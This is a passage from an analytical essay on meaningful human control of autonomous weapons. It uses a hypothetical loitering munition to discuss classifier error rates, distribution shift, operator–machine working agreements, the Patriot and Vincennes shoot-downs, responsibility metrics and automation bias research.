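| Fields where scouts have seen armour | 100 | 15 | 14.3 | 1.7 | 89% |
| Same fields after the armour has left | 85 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0% |

Halving the district doesn't help the officer, because the first detection is still as likely to be wrong as right. Restricting the search to the fields where scouts have seen armour raises the share of right detections to 89%, but puts five armoured vehicles out of reach. If the armour drives away before the munition arrives, however, the munition will probably attack a civilian vehicle. The chance of at least one false alarm among 85 civilian vehicles is 1 − 0.98^85, or about 82%, if the errors are independent. The domain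 therefore requires recent surveillance as well as a small area.

Alternatively, engineers could improve the classifier. For 95% of detections to be right across the whole district, with the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show this with 95% confidence, they would need to test the munition on about 3,000 unarmoured vehicles without a false alarm. Even then, the result would apply only if the test vehicles were a random sample of those the munition would meet.

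Errors are also not independent. If the software always confuses one model of harvester with a tank, it might make no mistakes in one district and dozens in the next. An officer who saw only the average error rate would not know this. A display that listed the vehicles most often confused with armour would be more useful.

### How well target recognition works

Published tests of military target recognition are rare, partly because armies keep their images secret. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of image detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames included tanks, other armoured vehicles, cars and people, sometimes behind trees or in snow. Because the dataset was new and private, none of the detectors could have been trained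 on it.

The researchers measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that rises as a detector finds more of the objects and falls as it makes false detections. The best overall score was 29.3%. On small objects seen from the air, no detector exceeded 10% on a stricter version of the measure, which requires a closer match between the box the software draws and the object's real outline. Small objects are those with an area of no more than 32 by 32 pixels, which may be the size of a vehicle in the image when a munition is still far away.

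These results don't show that fielded weapons perform this badly. The detectors were trained on civilian images, and the researchers concluded that training on military images is still crucial. They also found that some detectors lost marks for leaving a gun barrel out of the box around a tank, which would hardly matter in combat. But the test was easier than the munition's task in an important respect, because it put military and civilian vehicles in one class, so a detector could score full marks without telling a tank from a van.

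Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5% to 27.1%, but lowered its score on images taken from the ground from 26.9% to 18.9%. A designer who updates the software for one setting therefore can't assume it still works as well in another.

Reports from Ukraine give a more favourable picture of software trained for war. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. These figures don't measure how often the software mistakes a harvester for a tank, which an officer needs to know for the calculation above.

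It is also unclear how many of these weapons choose their own targets. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), another American think tank, wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine vision could lock on to a target but could not independently distinguish targets. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reported that, according to CSIS, no system on the Ukrainian battlefield found, selected and attacked targets entirely by itself.

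More recent Ukrainian reports describe something closer to the example munition. An expert quoted by UNN in September 2026 said that an operator could guide a drone to the target's area, where the drone would search for and identify the target on its own. He warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. In October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reported that a Russian Molniya drone had killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, and that debris showed it had chosen its target using an AI system. This wartime claim about an enemy weapon needs independent confirmation. Even if it is true, to judge the Russian crew's responsibility we would also need to know what area or target types they had set, which the report doesn't include.

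### Where the limits fail

A domain describes the world as its designers understood it, but the world may change. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) found that infrared detectors did significantly worse on satellite images of tiny ships, which differed sharply from the usual test data. Weather can cause a similar problem. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) built six sets of aerial images with different simulated weather so that researchers could study how detectors trained in one kind of weather perform in others.

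The munition could monitor itself for signs of drift and abandon its search if it found them. But *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that people comparing monitoring tools often overlook how long detection takes. A warning after 20 minutes would come too late if the munition had attacked after five.

The munition also cannot easily measure its own accuracy, because it gets no feedback in the field on which of its classifications were right. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that one family of methods for estimating a radar detector's accuracy from its own outputs tends to overestimate it under distribution shift. The paper proposes a better method, which compares those outputs with the mix of classes in the training data. For the munition,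 an unusual mix might mean either that the classifier was failing or that tanks were unusually common in the area.

Regular updates would reduce drift, and CSIS says that recognition models need a continuous supply of field data to stay accurate. But an army that updates its software every week instead of freezing it may not have time to measure each version's error rates, even if the updates improve the weapon.

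Enemies also cause drift on purpose. They may try to deceive the munition, though CSIS reports that some software can recognise decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. They can also exploit the munition's limits once they learn them. If it never attacks within 500 metres of a clinic, the enemy will park tanks near clinics, and the army using it will be tempted to reduce the distance.

False information can also produce the right result by luck. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a tank crew whose data feed shows civilians in front of a target. An enemy has faked the feed to protect the building, but by coincidence there really are civilians there. Holding fire is correct, yet the crew would have received the same warning if the street had been empty. Like the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves, a munition could build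 up a good record by luck, and its officer would have no reason to suspect a problem until it got a case wrong.

Civilians can move into danger while a munition approaches its target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a munition that recognises a vehicle from 1 kilometre away needs 36 seconds to reach it, long enough for someone to walk 50 metres. Devitt gives the example of a child who enters a target building after launch. With older weapons, people have generally considered such a death terrible but not immoral, because the person who fired had done their best with what they knew. This excuse is weaker if a designer could have made the munition turn away and chose not to.

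Proportionality is the hardest limit to write down. Arkin's prototype compares harm with military importance, but people have to rate each target's importance and decide how much harm each rating justifies. A commander who gives every target the highest rating effectively removes the limit. The right rating can also change during the flight. Destroying a tank that is about to attack a town might justify a risk to a nearby farmhouse, but if the tank begins to retreat ten minutes later, the same risk may be excessive.

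The officer can't make this judgement for each vehicle, but can consider the worst attack the domain permits, such as a strike on a tank 500 metres from the nearest house with a farm worker walking past. If that would be excessive, the area, time or target list has to shrink until the worst permitted attack would no longer be excessive. In some places no domain will be small enough, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that people may then have to decide not to use the system.

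## Shared understanding and division of work between operator and machine

Software can't enforce every limit of the munition's domain, so the officer has to judge the rest. To do that, the officer needs an accurate picture of the fields, what the munition is doing and what it cannot detect. The second Delft property, compatible representations, is meant to provide this picture. It requires the officer's and the munition's models to be compatible, including their models of which of them is doing what.

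Compatible models need not be identical. The munition's software may represent a tank as a shape with a position and a certainty score, while the officer thinks of a crew who might surrender. This difference is workable if the officer knows that the software has no category for surrender. A difference becomes dangerous when the two models contradict each other on something that matters. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a driver who believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. An officer might similarly assume that the munition will send back an image of any doubtful vehicle, when a recent update allows it to attack without sending one.

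Designers also have to decide how detailed each model should be. A car approaching a pedestrian may need only the person's position and path, or it may also need their age and likely intentions. The models should include the moral reasons behind the domain, and people must be able to update them. For instance, a map that marks the fields as empty becomes wrong if the harvest starts a week early.

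To turn this into requirements, the Delft team recommends co-active design, a method for working out what a human and a machine must communicate to each other, and when. The method requires observability, so that each can tell what the other is doing, and predictability, so that each can anticipate what the other will do next. The munition would be more observable if a display showed which vehicle it was examining, and more predictable if it always responded the same way to the same kind of vehicle.

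Some of this communication can happen without words. A machine can begin a manoeuvre and check whether the human reacts before committing to it. The munition might turn towards a vehicle and wait several seconds for an abort command. But this treats the officer's silence as consent, when the officer may be looking at another screen. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say designers need to validate such assumptions about people.

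### Moral perception

An officer with a distorted picture of the battlefield is more likely to make mistakes and harder to blame for them. De Greef and Leveringhaus (2015), in *Design for responsibility*, use the term "moral perception" for knowledge of the morally relevant facts, such as whether the people beside a vehicle are farm workers. They trace its importance to the Nuremberg trials, after which soldiers could no longer excuse a crime by saying they were following orders. By their account, soldiers must instead show that they could not have known the facts that made the order wrong.

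An operator who hits the wrong target may argue that the equipment restricted what they could see. If this is true, it would be unfair to blame the operator, and an army that buys such equipment weakens individual responsibility among its own soldiers. De Greef and Leveringhaus therefore want engineers to study how equipment affects what operators notice, and to minimise any distortion or unnecessary restriction.

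Physical distance is the most obvious restriction, but its effects are mixed. Operators far from the fighting may see the enemy as blips on a screen and become too ready to fire, but they also don't fear for their lives. De Greef and Leveringhaus cite the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, where frightened American soldiers interpreted what they saw to fit their fear that the villagers were guerrillas. A drone can also watch a place for longer than a jet and with better sensors, so its operator has more chance to notice civilians. Too little stress is also a problem, because bored operators become less alert.

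Autonomy adds a second restriction because the machine processes the sensor data before a person sees it. If the software passes on too little, it may leave out the farm worker. If it passes on everything from several cameras over many hours, the operator may not find the farm worker in time. The officer with the munition faces both problems. A display that shows only the vehicles classified as armour is an extreme case of passing on too little.

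### Two views and an agreement

One response to human error under stress is to take people out of the decision, which is how de Greef and Leveringhaus read Arkin's proposal. They agree with him that people interpret complex information badly under stress. But they objected in 2015 that machines could not interpret complex human behaviour, such as signs of hostile intent, as well as a calm person could. They proposed a partnership instead, and it works like this:

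1. The machine continuously builds its own interpretation of the situation, whether or not the operator is looking at the same object.
2. The operator forms a separate interpretation at the same time, and each interpretation has its own store.
3. The system compares the two and brings out the differences, with the arguments for each.
4. The operator uses the differences to check for morally relevant facts that they may have missed.

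The other part of the proposal is the working agreement, which explicitly divides tasks between the operator and the machine in advance. It can divide work by object as well as by type of task. For example, an operator who has to identify everything in an area might delegate the unambiguous objects, such as a radar installation, and keep the ambiguous ones. The terms can reflect how reliable designers and users think the software is, how serious a mistake would be, and any political limits on the mission. A cautious operator could delegate very little at first and more as trust grows.

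De Greef and Leveringhaus expect this to protect moral perception in two ways. The operator has less routine work and therefore less stress, and the machine's view may draw attention to something the operator overlooked. They call this view limited but "scrupulously objective". That is too generous, because a machine can apply a flawed test with perfect consistency, as the wolf classifier did.

### The naval study

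The evidence for the proposal comes from warships. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* describes the problem that navies face as smaller crews handle more information. People may be overwhelmed when a lot is happening, and when little is happening they may not build up the awareness they would need to intervene. Adaptive automation is meant to solve this by moving work between the crew and the machine as conditions change. Workload is usually the trigger for a move, but according to *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, any single measure of workload is unlikely to be much use.

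De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx (2010), in *Adaptive automation based on an object-oriented task model*, tested a system that combined several triggers and divided work object by object. Eight naval officers used it in a realistic simulation of a command centre. The study found efficiency gains of 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects. De Greef and Leveringhaus add that the officers liked the working agreements, especially under pressure, and were relieved to concentrate on the harder tasks. Some officers did not fully agree with the machine's interpretation but said they understood and respected it.

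A study like this can show that trained officers can use working agreements in a realistic setting and that the efficiency gain is probably large. Eight people are too few to rule out problems that affect a minority. If three in ten officers tended to overlook civilians when using the system, a sample of eight would still have about a 6% chance (0.7^8) of including none of them. The reported results also concern efficiency and opinion, and an officer can identify ships faster without noticing more morally relevant facts. De Greef and Leveringhaus themselves call the effect on moral perception only "potentially positive".

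### Experiments on moral decisions in teams

Later experiments studied moral decisions directly, though mostly in medicine. They used team design patterns, which are standard diagrams of who does which task and when. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* proposed these patterns as a common language for dividing moral decisions between people and software.

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to assign patients in a simulated pandemic to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, when there weren't enough beds. The participants first worked alone and then in three kinds of team, with 16 patients in each round. In the first team, the software gave advice and the participant made every decision. In the second, the software left difficult choices to the participant and handled the other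 patients, but the participant could overrule this division. In the third, the software decided everything, using values that the participant had stated in advance.

The advisory team comes closest to de Greef and Leveringhaus's idea of a second view. Participants took the advice as confirmation when it matched their own opinion, and many changed their decision when it didn't. They assumed the advice represented what doctors in general would do, and one said "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, the researchers had based it on the choices of ten people with no medical expertise, who had been told to ignore the shortage of beds. The participants had the wrong model of their partner, and the second view seems to have replaced their own judgement more often than tested it.

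Explanations could show the software's confidence, highlight the features that influenced a decision, or show why the software chose one option over another. Highlighting these features can reveal a bad reason for a decision, such as a patient's marital status. But participants hardly used the explanations while working, because they felt they had no time. One said of the third team, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Afterwards, participants still rated the explanations as useful.

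Even with the patients divided, participants still had to watch the software, because each bed it filled left one fewer for their own patients. Most found it hard to keep track. In the third team, they were all uncomfortable and did not feel responsible for decisions they couldn't overrule. All seven participants met the teams in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected these reactions.

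Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, ran a larger version with 21 people from outside medicine and varied the order of the teams. A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines for each patient. Overall, 54% of decisions complied, partly because the shortage of beds made full compliance impossible. Compliance was highest when the human and the software divided the patients, and next highest when the software advised. When the software decided alone, compliance was lower, and no better than when people worked without help.

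This is some evidence for working agreements, but in the same experiment, participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the teams, even though the software made every decision in one of them. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, an officer's statement that they felt in control of a munition is weak evidence that they were. The researchers also tested whether decisions followed participants' personal values, but found no relationship and concluded that their method of eliciting those values was probably unsuitable.

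In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 participants worked with a more and a less autonomous version of a software agent in a firefighting simulation. When the agent allocated a decision, it gave either no further information, the features that had contributed to the allocation, or the possible consequences. Moral trust, agreement with the agent and meaningful human control were all higher with the less autonomous version. That fits the triage results, in which people were least comfortable when they could not intervene.

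In his introduction to *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), Jan Maarten Schraagen argues that developers and certification authorities, as well as operators, need explanations so that they can examine a system before anyone relies on it. He also cites a 1987 study in which technicians using fault-diagnosis software had to follow incomplete instructions, guess their purpose and correct the software when it went wrong. The technicians therefore needed much of the expertise that the software was supposed to supply.

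Neither triage nor firefighting involves an enemy trying to deceive the software, and none of the participants had to decide whether to kill someone. The finding about time probably still applies to weapons, since an officer watching an attack will have even less time to read. That suggests giving the officer most explanations during training and planning, and showing only an image and a few words during the flight.

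### When a second view helps

The partnership proposal assumes that two views are better than one. Whether they are depends on how far their errors overlap and on what the operator does when they differ. Suppose that the officer and the munition's software each judge whether 1,000 vehicles are military. The officer is wrong about 100 of them and the software about 200, and the errors are independent. Then:

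- both are right about 720 vehicles;
- only the officer is wrong about 80;
- only the software is wrong about 180;
- both are wrong about 20.

The comparison reveals 260 disagreements, but it can't reveal the 20 shared errors, because there the two views agree. If *w* is the number of shared errors, *D* the number of disagreements and *x* the proportion of disagreements that the officer settles correctly, then:

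errors after comparison = *w* + *D*(1 − *x*)

| What the officer does about disagreements | Errors per 1,000 vehicles |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps their own view every time | 100 |
| Adopts the software's view every time | 200 |
| Settles 75% correctly | 85 |
| Settles 90% correctly | 46 |

The second view helps only if the officer settles more than 69% of the disagreements correctly; below that, it would be better to ignore it. The professionals who gave way to the advice of ten laypeople show that an officer could fall below that rate, and a general tendency to favour automated suggestions would make the problem worse.

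Overlapping errors limit the benefit of comparing the officer's view with the machine's, even if the officer settles every disagreement correctly. If both were wrong about 60 vehicles instead of 20, those 60 errors would remain however carefully the views were compared. Overlap is likely if the officer sees the fields only through the munition's own camera, since the same tree or tarpaulin blocks the view for both. A scout's report or a second drone at another angle would help more than a better display of the same pictures. The officer's view should also be independent of the software's. If the screen labels a vehicle "tank" before the officer has looked at it, the officer may never form a separate view. A designer could hide the label until the officer has recorded a judgement, which would add a few seconds.

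If the munition dives as soon as it recognises a vehicle, the officer may have only about half a minute to notice a difference, study the image and send an abort command, which may not be enough. Loitering weapons can give the officer more time by circling, but each circle uses up flight time and may let the target escape.

Another option is to let any disagreement stop the attack. The munition would then strike only vehicles that both it and the officer classified as military, so at most 20 of the 1,000 vehicles could be wrongful targets if the errors were independent. The army would forgo strikes on some real tanks among the 260 disagreements. This rule is attractive when time is short because it doesn't need the officer to be good at settling disagreements.

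### A working agreement for the loitering munition

The officer can't examine every vehicle and still use the weapon autonomously, so a working agreement could reserve the comparison for doubtful cases. The version below uses invented figures and assumes the domain described earlier.

| Object or task | Munition | Officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle classified as armour with high certainty and not on the list of common confusions | Selects and attacks it, after sending an image | Watches, and can abort |
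| Vehicle classified as armour with low certainty, or on the list of common confusions | Circles and sends an image; attacks only with approval | Records a judgement before seeing the software's label |
| People near a possible target | Cannot detect them; keeps sending video | Looks for civilians and for a crew that is surrendering, and aborts if necessary |
| Limits of area and time | Enforces them | Can tighten them but not extend them |
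| Expected harm to civilians | Supplies the map and the number of vehicles detected | Judges it before launch, and again if the situation changes |
| No reply to a request within 20 seconds | Leaves the vehicle and resumes the search | Accepts that a real target may escape |
| Radio link fails | Ends the search | Has accepted this before launch |

The munition acts as an autonomous weapon in the first row but not in the second, where a person approves the strike on the vehicle. A working agreement can therefore make the same weapon autonomous towards some objects and not others, and a single label for the whole weapon would hide this difference.

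*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) includes a similar pattern, in which the machine only recognises that a decision is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a human. It also advises that transfers of work should not surprise anyone. For the munition, this means a vehicle should never move from the second row to the first during a flight just because the certainty score has risen. The paper warns that its patterns support meaningful human control but do not guarantee it.

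The weakest part of this agreement is the boundary between its first two rows. Van den Bosch and colleagues observe that separating easy tasks from difficult ones in advance may be harder than it seems. Here the software separates them using its own certainty score. If it classifies a new model of harvester as a tank with high certainty, it will attack without approval, and the officer will see the image only as the munition dives. The officer can therefore review doubtful cases properly but has very little chance to review high-certainty mistakes, which need it most. Engineers could also send the officer a random sample of high-certainty vehicles, which would give some warning of such mistakes but would not catch all of them.

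### Responsibility for the agreement

De Greef and Leveringhaus hold that operators are responsible for the terms of their working agreements. They say this raises questions of foresight and negligence, which they leave aside. But whether the operator deserves blame often depends on the answers.

Suppose the list of common confusions includes a harvester used in the district, and the officer lets the munition attack such vehicles without approval to save time. If the munition then kills a farmer, the officer will have known of the danger and been able to avoid it. If the engineers had found the problem but left it off the list, most of the blame would shift to them. The case is harder if the officer received the list among 200 pages of documents on the morning of the attack. The information was available in a sense, but it may not be reasonable to expect the officer to have found it.

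An agreement can also go out of date. Terms that were sensible when the fields were empty may be reckless once refugees start using the farm tracks. An officer who sees the refugees on the video and changes nothing is at fault. If they are outside the camera's view, blame depends on whether somebody should have been checking the tracks, and the agreement should specify who.

De Greef and Leveringhaus also argue that even when a drone acts with full autonomy, someone in the chain of command decided to deploy it and is therefore responsible. Matthias and Sparrow would reply that deciding to deploy it isn't enough without knowledge and control of what follows. A working agreement answers part of that objection, because the officer can learn from it in advance what the machine will handle, but only if the officer understood the terms and was free to change them. If headquarters fixed the terms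 and the officer could only accept them, the "agreement" was really an order, and the people who wrote it are at least partly responsible for what it delegated.

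## Matching responsibility to ability and authority

An officer may know exactly what the munition can't detect, and may have accepted in the working agreement the job of watching for surrendering crews, but still be unable to stop an attack in time. The third Delft property, ability and authority, concerns cases like this. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the people around a system to be able to influence it throughout its operation and bring it back if it strays outside its moral domain, rather than serve as scapegoats when it does.

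They base the property on a rule that Frank Flemisch and his co-workers proposed for people who share control with machines, such as the drivers of highly automated cars:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes skill and the information, tools and time a person needs to see what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. Authority is what the person has permission to control. Officers should have authority only over what they are able to control, and be responsible only for what they have authority over. If the officer sees refugees on the video but needs permission from headquarters to abort, the officer has ability without authority. If headquarters refuses, it bears most of the blame for any deaths.

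The Delft team states this rule correctly but later reverses its first half, in practical advice that "authority should not be smaller than ability". The team's argument needs the original version, that ability should not be smaller than authority. Under the reversed version, an army could follow the rule while giving an officer full authority to abort and a radio that didn't work. The team gives an example of the same problem, a driver who has final authority over a car but, after a long spell of inattention, knows too little about the road to use it.

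Even in its correct form, the rule only limits how much responsibility a person can bear. It protects people from unfair blame, but it doesn't close a responsibility gap, because an army could satisfy it by holding nobody responsible for anything. To close the gap, the army also has to match everything the system can do, and is allowed to do, to the responsibilities of particular people, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require. For the munition, the officer might answer for the choice of field and hour, and the engineers for the published error rates, which the officer can neither check nor change.

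### How time limits ability

An anti-ship missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until it is roughly 30 kilometres from its target. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, it will hit the ship 30,000 / 300 = 100 seconds after the radar first detects it. The captain has less time than that to decide, because countermeasures need lead time:

time to decide = (*D* − *d*) / *v* − *s*

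Here *D* is the missile's distance when the radar detects it, *d* is the shortest distance at which firing would still help, *v* is the missile's speed, and *s* is the time the crew and software need to identify it. If *d* is 9 kilometres and *s* is 15 seconds, the captain has 55 seconds to decide. If four missiles arrive together and each needs a separate decision, the captain has less than 14 seconds for each.

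A captain who could veto every shot would have plenty of authority, but wouldn't have time to use it in a heavy attack. Navies therefore accept fully automatic fire from close-in guns, the last layer of a ship's defences. The automation researchers Inagaki and Sheridan argue more generally that whether a human should have final authority over a machine depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited.

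The captain can still be responsible for what the guns do because of decisions he or she made earlier. Before an attack, the captain has time to find out where airliners and friendly aircraft are flying and to decide whether the guns should be in automatic mode. The captain has the ability and the authority to make those decisions.

Much the same is true of the loitering munition. An officer supervising three munitions might have to watch two dives at once, with only about half a minute to abort each. The commander who assigned three munitions to one person would then share the blame for a missed abort, because that decision reduced the officer's ability to abort a dive without changing their formal authority to do so.

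### The Patriot shoot-downs

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had received no reply when it checked whether the aircraft was friendly. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms, and some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

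The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire. To use it well, they needed some reason to doubt the classification, but almost everything they knew about the object came from the system that had misclassified it. If the classification had been right, waiting might have gotten them killed. More authority wouldn't have helped them, but a second source of information about friendly aircraft or practice with false alarms might have.

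People in this position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, link this to designers' common habit of keeping a person in the system to deal with unexpected events even when no person could.

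But operators who blame the machine aren't always right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The Patriot crew, by contrast, had a wrong classification and little to check it against. An investigator could ask whether another trained and attentive crew, with the same displays and the same time to decide, would probably have acted differently. If not, the fault lies mainly with the people who designed the system, trained the crew or decided how to deploy them.

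### Measuring the human contribution

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, wanted a way to find such problems before anyone uses a system. Their model estimates how much a human contributes to a system's decisions beyond what the machine has already determined. It relies on entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. A choice that goes either way equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. For a weapon that classifies an object and lets an operator decide whether to attack it, the formula is:

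Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

*Z* is the weapon's final action, *X* is the operator's choice and *Y* is the machine's classification. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the operator's choice, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the classification. The result ranges from 0, when the classification fully determines the operator's choice, to 1, when the two are unrelated.

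Suppose that an operator attacks half the objects and departs from the machine's advice in 10% of cases, whichever way the advice goes. Then *H*(*X*) is 1 bit, and:

*H*(*X* | *Y*) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47

The operator's share is therefore about 0.47. An operator who always follows the advice has a share of zero. The share depends on the kind of departures as well as their number. If the operator still attacks half the objects but departs from the advice only by refusing recommended attacks, the same 10% departure rate gives a share of about 0.39.

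| Cases in which the operator departs from the advice | Operator's share |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

In the last row, an operator who always does the opposite of what the machine advises has a share of zero, because anyone who knows the advice can predict the operator's choice.

Douer and Meyer calculated the share of responsibility for an ideally rational operator who knows how good the machine is. They rated both the operator and the machine by sensitivity, which is how well each can tell targets from other objects. In their main example, a fifth of the objects are targets, and the operator and the machine's designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 20%, and if it is more than three times as sensitive,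 the share is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% when both are very sensitive and 60–80% when neither is, because a poor machine gives the operator less reason to defer.

Disagreement about values between the operator and the machine's designers raises the operator's share of responsibility. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, but its designers care much less than the operator does about hitting civilians. A rational operator will then trust the machine's advice less, and the operator's share can rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

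These results are a reason to doubt policies that only require a human "in the loop". As machines improve, operators who use them sensibly will contribute less and less, regardless of their formal role. Douer and Meyer warn that armies may keep people in place to satisfy regulations, and that these people may then face unjustified legal liability and blame themselves for outcomes they hardly affected.

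### Why a causal share is not moral responsibility

Douer and Meyer say they measure causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to what happens. Moral responsibility also depends on other things. An operator who tossed a coin to decide whether to attack would have a share of 1, the highest possible, and we would blame them severely for deciding that way. But an expert who ignored a useless machine and studied every object carefully could also have a share of 1, so the number doesn't distinguish recklessness from care.

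A low share can be misleading too. An officer might check every recommendation of a machine that is wrong in 1% of cases, and catch every mistake. If the officer attacks half the objects and the mistakes are evenly spread, the officer's share is only 0.08. The officer would get much more credit under the tracking condition, which concerns how the system would behave if the facts were different, because the officer would stop the attack whenever the machine wrongly recommended one. The entropy ratio depends on how often the operator changes the outcome, regardless of the reason.

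The formula also leaves out time. Douer and Meyer find that the share can be equal whether a weapon needs approval to attack or attacks unless somebody stops it. But if the officer is distracted or the minute runs out, only the second weapon attacks, which makes the two arrangements very different for the farmer in the munition's search area.

The ratio can still be useful to designers. If operators in realistic exercises almost never depart from the machine's advice, either the machine is nearly always right or the operators have stopped checking it, and someone needs to find out which. Douer and Meyer caution that their calculation assumes stable conditions, so an estimate from one exercise may not apply after the software changes or the operators gain experience. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds measures for a single past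 event, which would be more useful to an investigator, although these too concern causal responsibility.

### Whether people behave as the model predicts

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model with the behaviour of 60 students. Each student played a factory inspector who had to reject defective items. The items were rectangles, and the defective ones were taller on average, but the heights of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified each item. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

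The researchers made the task hard for half the students and easier for the rest by changing how far the groups overlapped. Every student worked with two machines, one that was right about 69% of the time and another about 87%. They had 100 trials with each, and the first 50 were for learning.

| Student's task | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
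| Hard | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except in the second row. Students who were bad at the task and had a good machine to help them contributed nearly four times as much as they should have. They overestimated themselves. With the machine's help, they performed at a level equivalent to about 84% correct answers, compared with 87% for the machine alone, so they would have done better if they had followed the light every time.

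In this experiment, people with poor information increased their causal responsibility by making the outcomes worse, so it is hard to recommend that designers simply increase the human share. An officer who confidently misreads a blurred image might similarly overrule a correct warning from the munition. The remedy is to improve the officer's ability, for example with a second camera angle, before encouraging more intervention.

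The students had nothing like an officer's training, and nobody died when they made a mistake. They also received feedback after every trial, which officers rarely get. The officer may learn within hours that a strike hit a harvester, or may never find out. Without feedback, an officer would probably find it even harder to judge when to trust the machine.

### Automation bias

Other experiments have found automation bias, a tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can cause errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person acts on the machine's bad advice. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

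In the first experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 135 undergraduates decided whether a simulated drone should attack each of 12 destinations, some of which held violent enemies and others civilian allies. At each destination, the students saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each. They reversed their judgements when an AI adviser then disagreed with them, even though it did so at random. Like the Patriot crew, they had very little evidence of their own with which to defend their judgements.

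Kahn and colleagues tested people with more relevant training, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. These came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

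Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The rates are 6.5% and 11.6% in the paper's discussion and 14% and 23% in its summary tables, but the ratio is similar. Cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't, while the public's rates were nearly equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In the easier rounds, where all the features were visible enough to check, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials.

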